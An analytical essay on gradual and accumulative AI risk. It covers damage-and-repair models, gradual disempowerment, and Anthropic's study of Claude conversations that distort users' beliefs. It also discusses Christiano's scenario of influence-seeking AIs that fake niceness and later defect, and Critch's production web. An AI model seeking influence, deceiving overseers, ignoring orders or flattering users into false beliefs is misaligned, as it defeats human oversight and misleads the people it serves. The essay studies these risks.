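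COVID-19 supports both sides, though. Global connections spread the virus and the disruption, but they also carried vaccines and expertise, and much of the recovery was global too. Barak contrasts the quick response to the pandemic with the slow response to climate change. He suspects that AI risks may be more like climate change because they are diffuse and politically contested. If he's right, success against sudden emergencies is weak evidence that societies will handle accumulating harms well.

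In the model, a society where h is 8 could survive shocks of up to 60 points for centuries if it had time to recover between them. Its citizens might reasonably conclude that it was resilient, but they would have little evidence about what would happen if h rose to 12. Historical resilience is therefore reassuring only if AI doesn't add harms much faster than societies are used to.

But AI could also improve repair. If the 0.5 in the formula rises to 0.6, a society with an h of 13 no longer collapses, and damage settles at about 32. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run, and thinks economic growth from AI could pay for a much stronger social safety net. *Why do we need social singularity?* also objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only make things worse. The risk of collapse therefore depends heavily on whether AI improves repair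 as fast as it adds harms, and neither Kasirzadeh's scenario nor the model shows whether it will.

### Could the theory explain anything?

After almost any disaster, a historian could find a dozen earlier problems and say that they had accumulated, so this kind of explanation is of little use before a disaster happens. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes its own scenario as "unsatisfying" because it is hard to predict which danger will strike first or know what to do about it.

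Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that her account is too complex to yield predictions. She replies that its complexity is an advantage because it directs researchers to monitor critical thresholds and look for early signs of instability. Her reply would be stronger if she had named a threshold, but she leaves that for future work.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why such work is difficult. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a gradual loss of independent judgment leaves no comparable record. Causes are also hard to separate. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI companion, the companion may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Averages can hide the problem too, since the same product may help some users and harm others.

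Li and colleagues argue that these difficulties aren't evidence that the risk is absent. The difficulties aren't evidence that it's present either, so researchers have to specify what counts as a bad outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. Many changes in people's beliefs and habits are harmless or even welcome, and later interventions can weaken a harmful pattern before it becomes serious.

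The damage-and-repair model makes one testable prediction, that recovery slows down well before a collapse. When h is 4.5, the effect of a small disturbance shrinks by about 40% a year, but when h is 12, it shrinks by only about 10% a year. If harms from AI are accumulating in this way, societies should take longer and longer to recover from cyberattacks, market crashes or blackouts of similar size. If recovery times stayed the same or fell as the use of AI spread, that would count against the theory. The test is imperfect because no two shocks are quite alike and slower recovery could have other causes, but researchers can look for the slowdown before a collapse happens.

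### Does a collapse have to be permanent?

Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies by pointing to global connections, which explain why a modern collapse might spread further, but not why nobody could ever rebuild. Her scenario ends with the potential for irreversible collapse, but she doesn't trace the steps that would make it irreversible.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the claim that people would not recover from a disaster needs its own argument, separate from the evidence for the disaster itself. People live in many places and circumstances, so some groups may adapt even after an extreme disaster. Survivors would not have to recreate today's institutions or technologies, as long as they kept or regained what they needed for a viable future.

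Collapse is permanent in the model only because the model assumes that new harms keep arriving at the same rate however much damage there is. But a blackout across three continents would also switch off many of the AI systems causing the harm. If that cut h from 12 to 4.5, the society would recover from any damage below 90. A smaller cut might not be enough. Once damage had reached 80, h would have to fall below 8 before the damage began to shrink, even though the same society had once been stable at 12. Tackling the causes after a collapse would therefore take much more work than tackling them early.

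A collapse could still become permanent if survivors faced engineered pandemics or continuing wars, or if a regime seized power in the chaos and locked in its rule. On the expected-value definition, a collapse could count as existential even if recovery were possible. If survivors had a 40% chance of recovering fully and the future were worth almost nothing otherwise, the collapse would destroy about 60% of the expected value of humanity's future.

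Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right about the route to a collapse, but accumulated accidents could prevent recovery only by chance, while a superintelligence could do so deliberately. She also mentions a weaker version, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential, and the evidence supports this version considerably better.

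## How could people lose influence while every AI does as it is told?

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm involves blackouts, market crashes and wars, but people could also lose influence without anything visibly going wrong. AI could do its jobs well, and everyone who hands it a job could have a sensible reason for doing so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry that, even if no AI rebels, economies and governments will stop needing people, and that being needed gives people more influence than they realise.

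Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
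4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will make it easier to pursue those rewards.
5. The systems influence one another, so when one drifts it can pull the others along.
6. If they all drift far enough, people could lose their influence for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

No large society has ever run without human work, so nobody has seen what happens when implicit control disappears.

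People could lose influence even if every AI is obedient, because each AI obeys somebody in particular. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the argument, gave the example of clickbait in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Viewers often regret watching clickbait and the people who make it know this, but anyone who makes something better gets fewer views. If every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, the market would still reward clickbait, and the AIs would help to make more of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that getting AI to do what people want is only the first phase, and that in the second, people have to keep control of the future even though AI is better than they are at essentially everything.

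### What people gain from having work to sell

Workers receive about 60% of economic output, according to Kulveit and colleagues. This gives ordinary people money to spend, and firms compete for that money by making things people want. Workers can also strike, resign, or refuse to do something they think is wrong.

When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others. AI might be able to do those too, and firms have reasons to prefer it, since they can copy it at will and don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have fewer good accountants to hire and a stronger reason to use AI.

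Economists often object that people will always find work at some wage, since even someone who is worse than a machine at everything is less bad at some things than at others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks hiring people might be more trouble than it's worth. Firms today wouldn't want to employ twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Once machines are much more reliable than adults, letting a human surgeon operate might seem as irresponsible as employing a child does now.

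Wages could rise for years before this happens. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another until none is left, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. While many tasks still require people, cheap machines make the work around those tasks more productive, which makes the people who do them more valuable. When too few such tasks remain to occupy everyone, workers have to compete directly with machines. Healthy wages in the early years are therefore weak evidence about what comes later.

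People could also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 5%. People would be five times as rich, but they would direct only a twentieth of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period before any such scarcity, but admits that this part of the story is vague.

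### Culture that doesn't depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as variants that compete to spread. Harmful ones can spread widely, but until now there has been a limit to their harm, because an ideology that destroys its whole community of believers also destroys the people who would pass it on. AI removes this limit if it can create, spread and consume culture by itself.

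An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to adopt the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but nobody had designed it to spread.

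Duvenaud's example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried to retire when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. Many users had become attached to the old model and protested, so OpenAI kept it. Duvenaud concedes that this wasn't disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. He takes it as a sign that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources, and perhaps eventually rights.

A culture can also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might end up in a similar position. This is the least developed part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they don't explain how much cultural influence people can lose before they can no longer run their own affairs.

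### Why a government might stop investing in its people

The argument about the state is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a government spends $5,000 a year on a person's education and health, and this raises what the person produces by $20,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $6,000 and comes out $1,000 ahead. Now suppose that machines do most of the valuable work and the same spending raises the person's output by only $2,000. The government gets back $600 and loses $4,400. It may still spend the money because voters demand it or because its leaders care, but it no longer has a financial reason to. (These figures are invented, but they show how the incentive can change even if the tax rate and the cost of the services don't.)

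A government also has less reason to keep people content when it doesn't depend on taxing their wages. A general strike would do far less harm to a government funded by taxes on data centres than to one funded by taxes on wages. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) notes that governments in need of tax revenue have stronger incentives to make concessions to taxpayers.

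Governments have also needed people to fight for them. Duvenaud recounts an explanation that Prussia began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating the older kind and needed large numbers of trained men. The Prussian elite therefore gave ordinary people more schooling, though reluctantly. Kulveit and colleagues also think that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. If military and economic competition pushed governments to empower people when that was useful, it could push them to disempower people when empowering them is no longer useful.

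Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse orders, which protects people even under dictators. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from refusals, coups or mass protests. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. All of this could happen without anyone abolishing elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority but the real decisions are made elsewhere.

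### What oil states can and can't tell us

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil producers are the usual examples. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

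Saudi Arabia fits this description. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that its government gets most of its wealth from oil and gives many well-connected people comfortable, undemanding jobs, which they can lose if they cause political trouble. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also mentions Oman and Venezuela. Venezuela fits less well, because it was an oil-dependent democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

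Norway doesn't fit this pattern. It was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Botswana is another exception, having earned much of its income from diamonds and held competitive elections since independence. Economists also disagree about whether resource wealth is a curse in general, and the title of one 2019 paper, *The artefact of the Natural Resources Curse*, calls the curse an artefact.

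Some governments need their people but treat them terribly. Slave societies depended on the work of the people they enslaved, and North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers. Being needed evidently doesn't protect people if a government can force them to work. It protects them better when the government needs skill, initiative and willing cooperation, which are hard to get by force. Duvenaud makes roughly this claim about the West, where he thinks governments allowed freedom and private property because these were the best way to achieve growth.

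Norway is encouraging because it had its institutions in place before it found oil, as today's democracies would before AI took over most of the work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and even Saudi Arabia needs people to guard its oilfields. No oil state has been able to replace nearly everyone, so these cases support the claim that a government's sources of income matter, but they don't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

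### How losses spread and become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the state would restrain the economy, or that voters with a healthy culture would restrain the state.

Businesses can influence the institutions that are supposed to regulate them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. An economy that no longer serves people could likewise weaken those institutions.

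Secondly, using one system to fix another gives the first more power over people. If wages disappear and the government supports everyone instead, people depend on the government for their living, which gives it leverage over them just when it needs them less. If the government protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

Third, people could lose influence without anyone planning it, because the same incentives to use AI operate throughout society. A company that uses AI gets cheaper work, a government gets faster administration, and a lonely person gets patient company.

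*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites recommendation algorithms, which it says have radicalised politics and eroded trust within a decade. Even if that's right, it shows only that algorithms can affect politics. The spiral could start equally well with job losses.

The loss could become irreversible because people would be losing the means they use to correct mistakes. A strike works if an employer needs workers, a boycott works if a firm needs its customers' money, and a revolution usually requires some soldiers to change sides. People can also lose skills. *Policy myopia* describes a sequence in which institutions come to regard human deliberation as slow and delegate more decisions to AI, and people then get so little practice that they can't tell when a decision is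 wrong. The AIs' own values might also change after people have handed over power.

By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, the loss would be existential only if people had no realistic way to recover. Kulveit and colleagues explain why each step would make recovery harder, but they don't show when it would become impossible, and people may resist long before then.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

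The argument so far has relied on history and incentives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in how people use AI by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

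A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". For reality distortion, a conversation counted as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

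| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

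In many of these cases the AI was doing what the user asked. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, sent them word for word, and came back for more. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. A company that trains its AI to please users in the short term could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

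The study counts actual harm only if a user reveals it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues regard those rates as lower bounds. The estimates could also be too high. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human ones more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that allows it to call a moderate case severe. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a small number of false alarms can inflate the estimate considerably. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, those with at least moderate potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed.

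The study can't show whether whole societies are losing influence, and it doesn't try to. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while losing their job and living under a government that ignores them, and the study would not count them as situationally disempowered. But it suggests a possible link between situational disempowerment and a society's loss of influence. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams stop exercising their own judgment, more and more important work might reflect values that nobody holds.

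### What the job figures show

If economies are starting to need people less, employment data should eventually show it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. In June, Goldman Sachs modeled the net effect and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. But companies may blame AI for cuts that have other causes. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

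The monthly figures also don't show a steady rise. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, the lowest figure of the year. The AI boom is also creating a lot of work for now. Construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend, though those jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Total US employment fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected it to rise by 90,000.

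Some groups of workers are doing worse than others. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman Sachs as saying in August that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that found employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than expected. Older workers may find it harder to recover from a layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most.

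All this could be the start of gradual disempowerment, or it could be the ordinary effect of a new technology that hurts some occupations and helps others. A better test would be whether workers' share of total income falls a long way and stays down. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

### Wouldn't people still own the machines?

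Tom Davidson objects in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if AI does all the work and people own the AI, then people receive all the income. They don't need to understand how their companies make money, because AI can invest for them. If they have most of the money, they also remain the main customers for culture, so AI has to produce things they like. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that shareholders already get the profits from companies they know little about.

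Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. Duvenaud compares people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. In 2025 most people couldn't buy shares in leading AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI, because these weren't listed on a stock exchange. Losing your savings is also much worse if you can't earn a wage to replace them. And property rights work only as long as the state enforces them, which again raises the question of why it would.

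These replies show more convincingly that most people could lose out than that everyone would. The English aristocracy lost ground to other people, and private AI companies have human owners. Davidson accepts that a small group could end up with the wealth and power, and considers this a more plausible danger than everyone being disempowered. Distributed power would then have gradually become concentrated. This could still be an existential catastrophe if the group's rule were permanent and bad enough, but humans would be in charge.

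### Couldn't voters tax the machines?

Davidson also argues that if AI systems did earn money of their own, people could easily tax it at more than 50% and share out the proceeds. If the economy grew a hundredfold, even a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today.

Politicians and companies are already discussing such taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has emphasised taxation as a way to redistribute income if AI displaces workers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund that would distribute gains from owning AI.

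A country's choice of tax matters, especially if foreigners own the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign company provides the AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee, and books the income abroad. With no tax on this income, 13.1% of the country's output flows abroad and foreigners end up owning 69% of its capital. Corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the profits are booked abroad. A levy on AI revenue raises the most money, while a tax on the outgoing payments, with the proceeds rebated, does more to reduce inequality and foreign ownership. Redistribution can work in this model, but a country that relies on its existing corporate tax might realise too late that it needs a different one.

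People would have to keep winning the vote, which would be politically difficult. Duvenaud worries that if everyone lives on a government income, each group can get more only by persuading the government to favour it over others. Groups would then fight over politics constantly, and governments might restrict protest to keep order. *Token Taxes* therefore recommends passing the taxes early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

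Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies treat them relatively well because they vote. But the government still needs the workers they live among, who are their children and expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how well a democracy would look after its people if none of them worked.

### Wouldn't obedient AIs warn us?

Duvenaud thinks good advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope. An AI that understood politics and cared about its user could warn them that a law would weaken their rights, or that they were handing over too much.

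But a warning doesn't help if people can't act on it together. Duvenaud points out that people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AIs that are entirely on the citizens' side. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help build a bomb, but a government might also forbid it from helping to organise a really effective protest. Officials would then have AIs that did whatever they wanted, while everyone else had a restricted version.

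Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They would have truthful, superhuman advisers and good reasons to cooperate, because they would deal with each other repeatedly. He doesn't see how competition could be fierce enough to make them lose control anyway.

One answer is that the person formally in charge of an institution doesn't always control it. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say over what it collects. An AI that faithfully followed a ministry's rules might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. But English kings lost power partly through struggles that everyone could see. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history is therefore poor evidence that today's rulers could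 lose power without noticing. The case that rulers too would lose control depends on how strongly they compete with each other, or on their AIs being less truthful than Davidson assumes.

### How likely do the two sides think it is?

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He counts an outcome as bad if the world has lost almost everything he values, even if people are still alive in some form. He didn't say how much of that risk comes from gradual disempowerment and how much from a sudden loss of control. He thinks the most likely future combines the two, with people's control over the state weakening until a coup or an AI takeover becomes easy.

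His estimate also depends on what he counts as bad. If he thought a world of flourishing, competing non-human beings would be good, he would lower it to 5% or 10%. At least 60 percentage points therefore come from his view that such a world would be a loss. Someone could agree with all his predictions and still reject his estimate.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which people solve the technical problem of making AI do what they want, but everyone still loses influence, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Duvenaud's figure, which includes all of those outcomes. Both are personal judgments rather than the results of a model, and Duvenaud describes himself as an amateur in the history, sociology and economics involved.

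## How can competition take the world where no one wants to go?

Davidson doubts that competition could be fierce enough to make well-advised leaders lose control against their will. But competition doesn't have to be especially fierce to leave everyone worse off, even when they all see what is happening.

### One hundred firms and a precaution

Suppose each of 100 firms takes a precaution, such as paying people to check what its AI does. A firm that drops the precaution gains 10 but causes damage of 200, which all 100 firms share equally. It bears only 2 of its own damage, so it gains 8 overall whatever the others do. Every firm therefore drops the precaution. Each then gains 10 but bears 200 in damage, 2 from each firm, which leaves it 190 worse off than if all had kept the precaution.

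A conscientious firm can't avoid this outcome by itself. If it keeps the precaution while the other 99 drop theirs, it loses 198 instead of 190. Truthful advisers don't help much either, because no firm has miscalculated.

Economists call this a collective action problem. In this example, a firm keeps the precaution only if it bears more than a twentieth of the damage it causes. Fifteen equal firms would all keep it, while twenty-five would all drop it. Spreading AI among more developers makes it harder for any one of them to take over, but it can also give each less reason to be careful. A fine of 10 would solve the problem for any number of firms, if somebody could enforce it. Governments can fine firms, but nobody can reliably fine the governments of powerful countries.

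### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that competition between groups has already moved nearly all of humanity onto a path that most people would probably have rejected. Farming produced more food from the same area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the foragers had to leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, almost everyone was a farmer.

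Yet early farmers were often hungrier and sicker than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band of foragers that fully understood the trade-off could still have lost its land to neighboring farmers.

This is a plausible reading of how farming spread, though not the only one. If it's right, gradual and distributed change went against most people's interests for a very long time. It wasn't an existential catastrophe, since farming eventually led to societies far richer and healthier than any band of foragers. Assadi calls an uncontrolled future caused by competition an "evolutionary future", and deliberately leaves open whether it would be bad.

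This kind of competition is easy to overlook today because societies can still make uncompetitive choices. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it's generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Most people now live far above subsistence, but if growth ends and populations keep rising, they'll have less to spare for anything that doesn't help them survive. Technology also changes so fast now that no set of practices has time to displace the others before conditions change. If technology ever stopped changing, the most competitive practices could spread everywhere and stay.

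At human speeds, both of these could be centuries away. AI could bring them much closer, because software can copy itself in seconds, while people take about two decades to raise a child.

### Selection without intention

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that are enough for natural selection: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. Selection can therefore happen without genes and without anyone intending the result.

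AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. Developers build many variants, make new models out of old ones, and copy whatever sells. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that has become tied into payroll, billing and half the company's other software. When the company cuts costs, it will probably switch off the first. After many such decisions, the systems still running will tend to be hard to switch off, even if none of them wants to survive.

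Suppose that some AI agents put growth first, while the rest sometimes sacrifice growth for other things they care about. The growth-first agents begin as 1% of the total and grow 5% faster per generation. Their ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so they reach half of the total after about 94 generations, when 1.05ⁿ = 99. That takes about a century if a generation lasts a year, and less than two years if it lasts a week.

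For much of that time the growth-first agents would look unimportant. After 47 generations, halfway through, they'd still be only 9% of the total. Starting with fewer doesn't help much. If they began as one in a million, they'd take about 283 generations to reach half, which is only three times as long. A single purge therefore only delays them, and steady suppression works much better. Removing 5% of the growth-first agents in every generation would multiply their numbers relative to the others by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each time, so their share would slowly shrink.

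The example assumes that putting growth first is always an advantage, which is far from certain. Selection can also produce friendliness, as it has in dog breeding. If customers abandon AIs that harm people, harmless AIs will spread. But customers can only select for what they notice, so an AI that only seems helpful may sell as well as one that really is helpful.

### What happens when AI pursues what people can measure?

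In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) focuses on the gap between seeming helpful and being helpful. He describes two problems that could arise if AI is in fairly wide use and developers have failed at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

Trial and error works well only for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn this way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources.

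Institutions already favour measurable goals, and Christiano expects AI to make this much worse. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces could reduce complaints by suppressing them. Shareholders would still own the companies on paper, but if they tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers might manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

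For a while, people could notice these failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to do this, and they'd need AI to fix the measures, which would bring back the original problem. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a time, so even well-informed observers might disagree about whether anything was wrong.

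Christiano's second problem is that training can select for AI systems that seek influence. Developers search through many possible patterns of behaviour and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because pleasing the developers is a good way to gain influence. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He finds it very plausible that it would by default, but notes that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goals before they are clever enough to fake them.

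Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as they depended on people. They might stop during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when so many automated systems could fail at once that, for the first time, people couldn't recover. Each failure would make the disturbance worse and set off others. People could also lose control quietly, with generals giving an order and the automated army ignoring it. There might be little warning, because people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one.

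Having many developers wouldn't necessarily help. Christiano thinks that once influence-seeking patterns exist, a messy, distributed world gives them more ways to expand. He thinks the problems are worse if progress is fast, but he is still scared if it takes several years. His argument is much weaker if developers solve intent alignment, because he presents both problems as results of failing to solve it.

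### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies but soon does most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs anything from outside. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

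People get excellent goods at very low prices, so it's hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm. The boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

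Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the economies of those countries boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. If you want to stop one friend from going, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind.

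Competition keeps the production web on course in much the same way. If one company slows down to be careful, others take its business. Critch therefore thinks that fixing or closing individual companies wouldn't be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

Christiano objected in the comments that the AIs in this story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI really served its shareholders might produce as much as possible, but it would eventually spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If the shareholders were running out of oxygen, it would work very hard to get them some. Competition explains why companies would produce a lot, but not why none of that production would go to people.

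Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose a board regularly meets its AI chief executive to make sure it still understands what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, and antitrust law may make agreement harder. This is the same problem as that of the 100 firms, with the meetings as the precaution.

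Critch also points out that small imperfections can add up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what people wanted and the losses multiplied, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. But the losses multiply only if nobody corrects them. A board that noticed it was short of drinking water would presumably bring back the meetings. The story shows how competition could weaken alignment, but extinction would require the AIs to become both less aligned and too powerful to stop before the harm was obvious.

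A reviewer of Critch's post also doubts that companies would automate as readily as the story assumes, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes. The reviewer expects that a more detailed scenario could answer most of these doubts. Still, even a delay in automation would matter if people used it to agree on rules.

### Could the values of nearly aligned AIs drift?

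Competition could also cause trouble even if AIs start out almost perfectly aligned and never deceive anyone. Suppose AI's share of economic output goes from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. As in other scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people keep their titles but hand over the real decisions to AIs. At first, the AIs are happy to work for people, even though their values differ slightly from what people want.

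Those values then change, partly because some AIs do better than others and partly because AIs influence one another as people do. Each change is small and looks harmless. Eventually the AIs decide it would be better to follow rules other than human instructions, and people can't stop them. Because AI has sped up everything else, this takes years or decades instead of centuries.

Human values drift, and governments that try to stop this with school lessons and laws have had limited success. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because developers can choose what an AI learns, test it repeatedly and restore an earlier version, while people can't control most of what their children hear and rightly object to brainwashing. But possible AIs vary more than people do, and someone who quickly creates an AI for a single job may not care how its values affect the rest of the world.

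The story also has to explain why AIs would drift from slightly different values to disobedience. Random changes could cancel out or stay small. Selection explains the drift only if AIs that care less about people have an advantage and nobody removes that advantage.

### Why a smooth takeoff might still end badly

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, LessWrong writer Raemon (2025) grants even more optimistic assumptions: superintelligent AI is somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems tell developers a fair amount about stronger ones, and defensive technology can stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. In this scenario, the Earth begins as a protected zone, and something like property rights exists. But developers never fully solve alignment, so they can't safely rely on the most powerful systems, and nobody gains overall control.

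Raemon still guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 very unrealistic. "Gone" could mean that people are killed, die out, turn into software without clearly having agreed to it, or have to change themselves beyond recognition to keep up.

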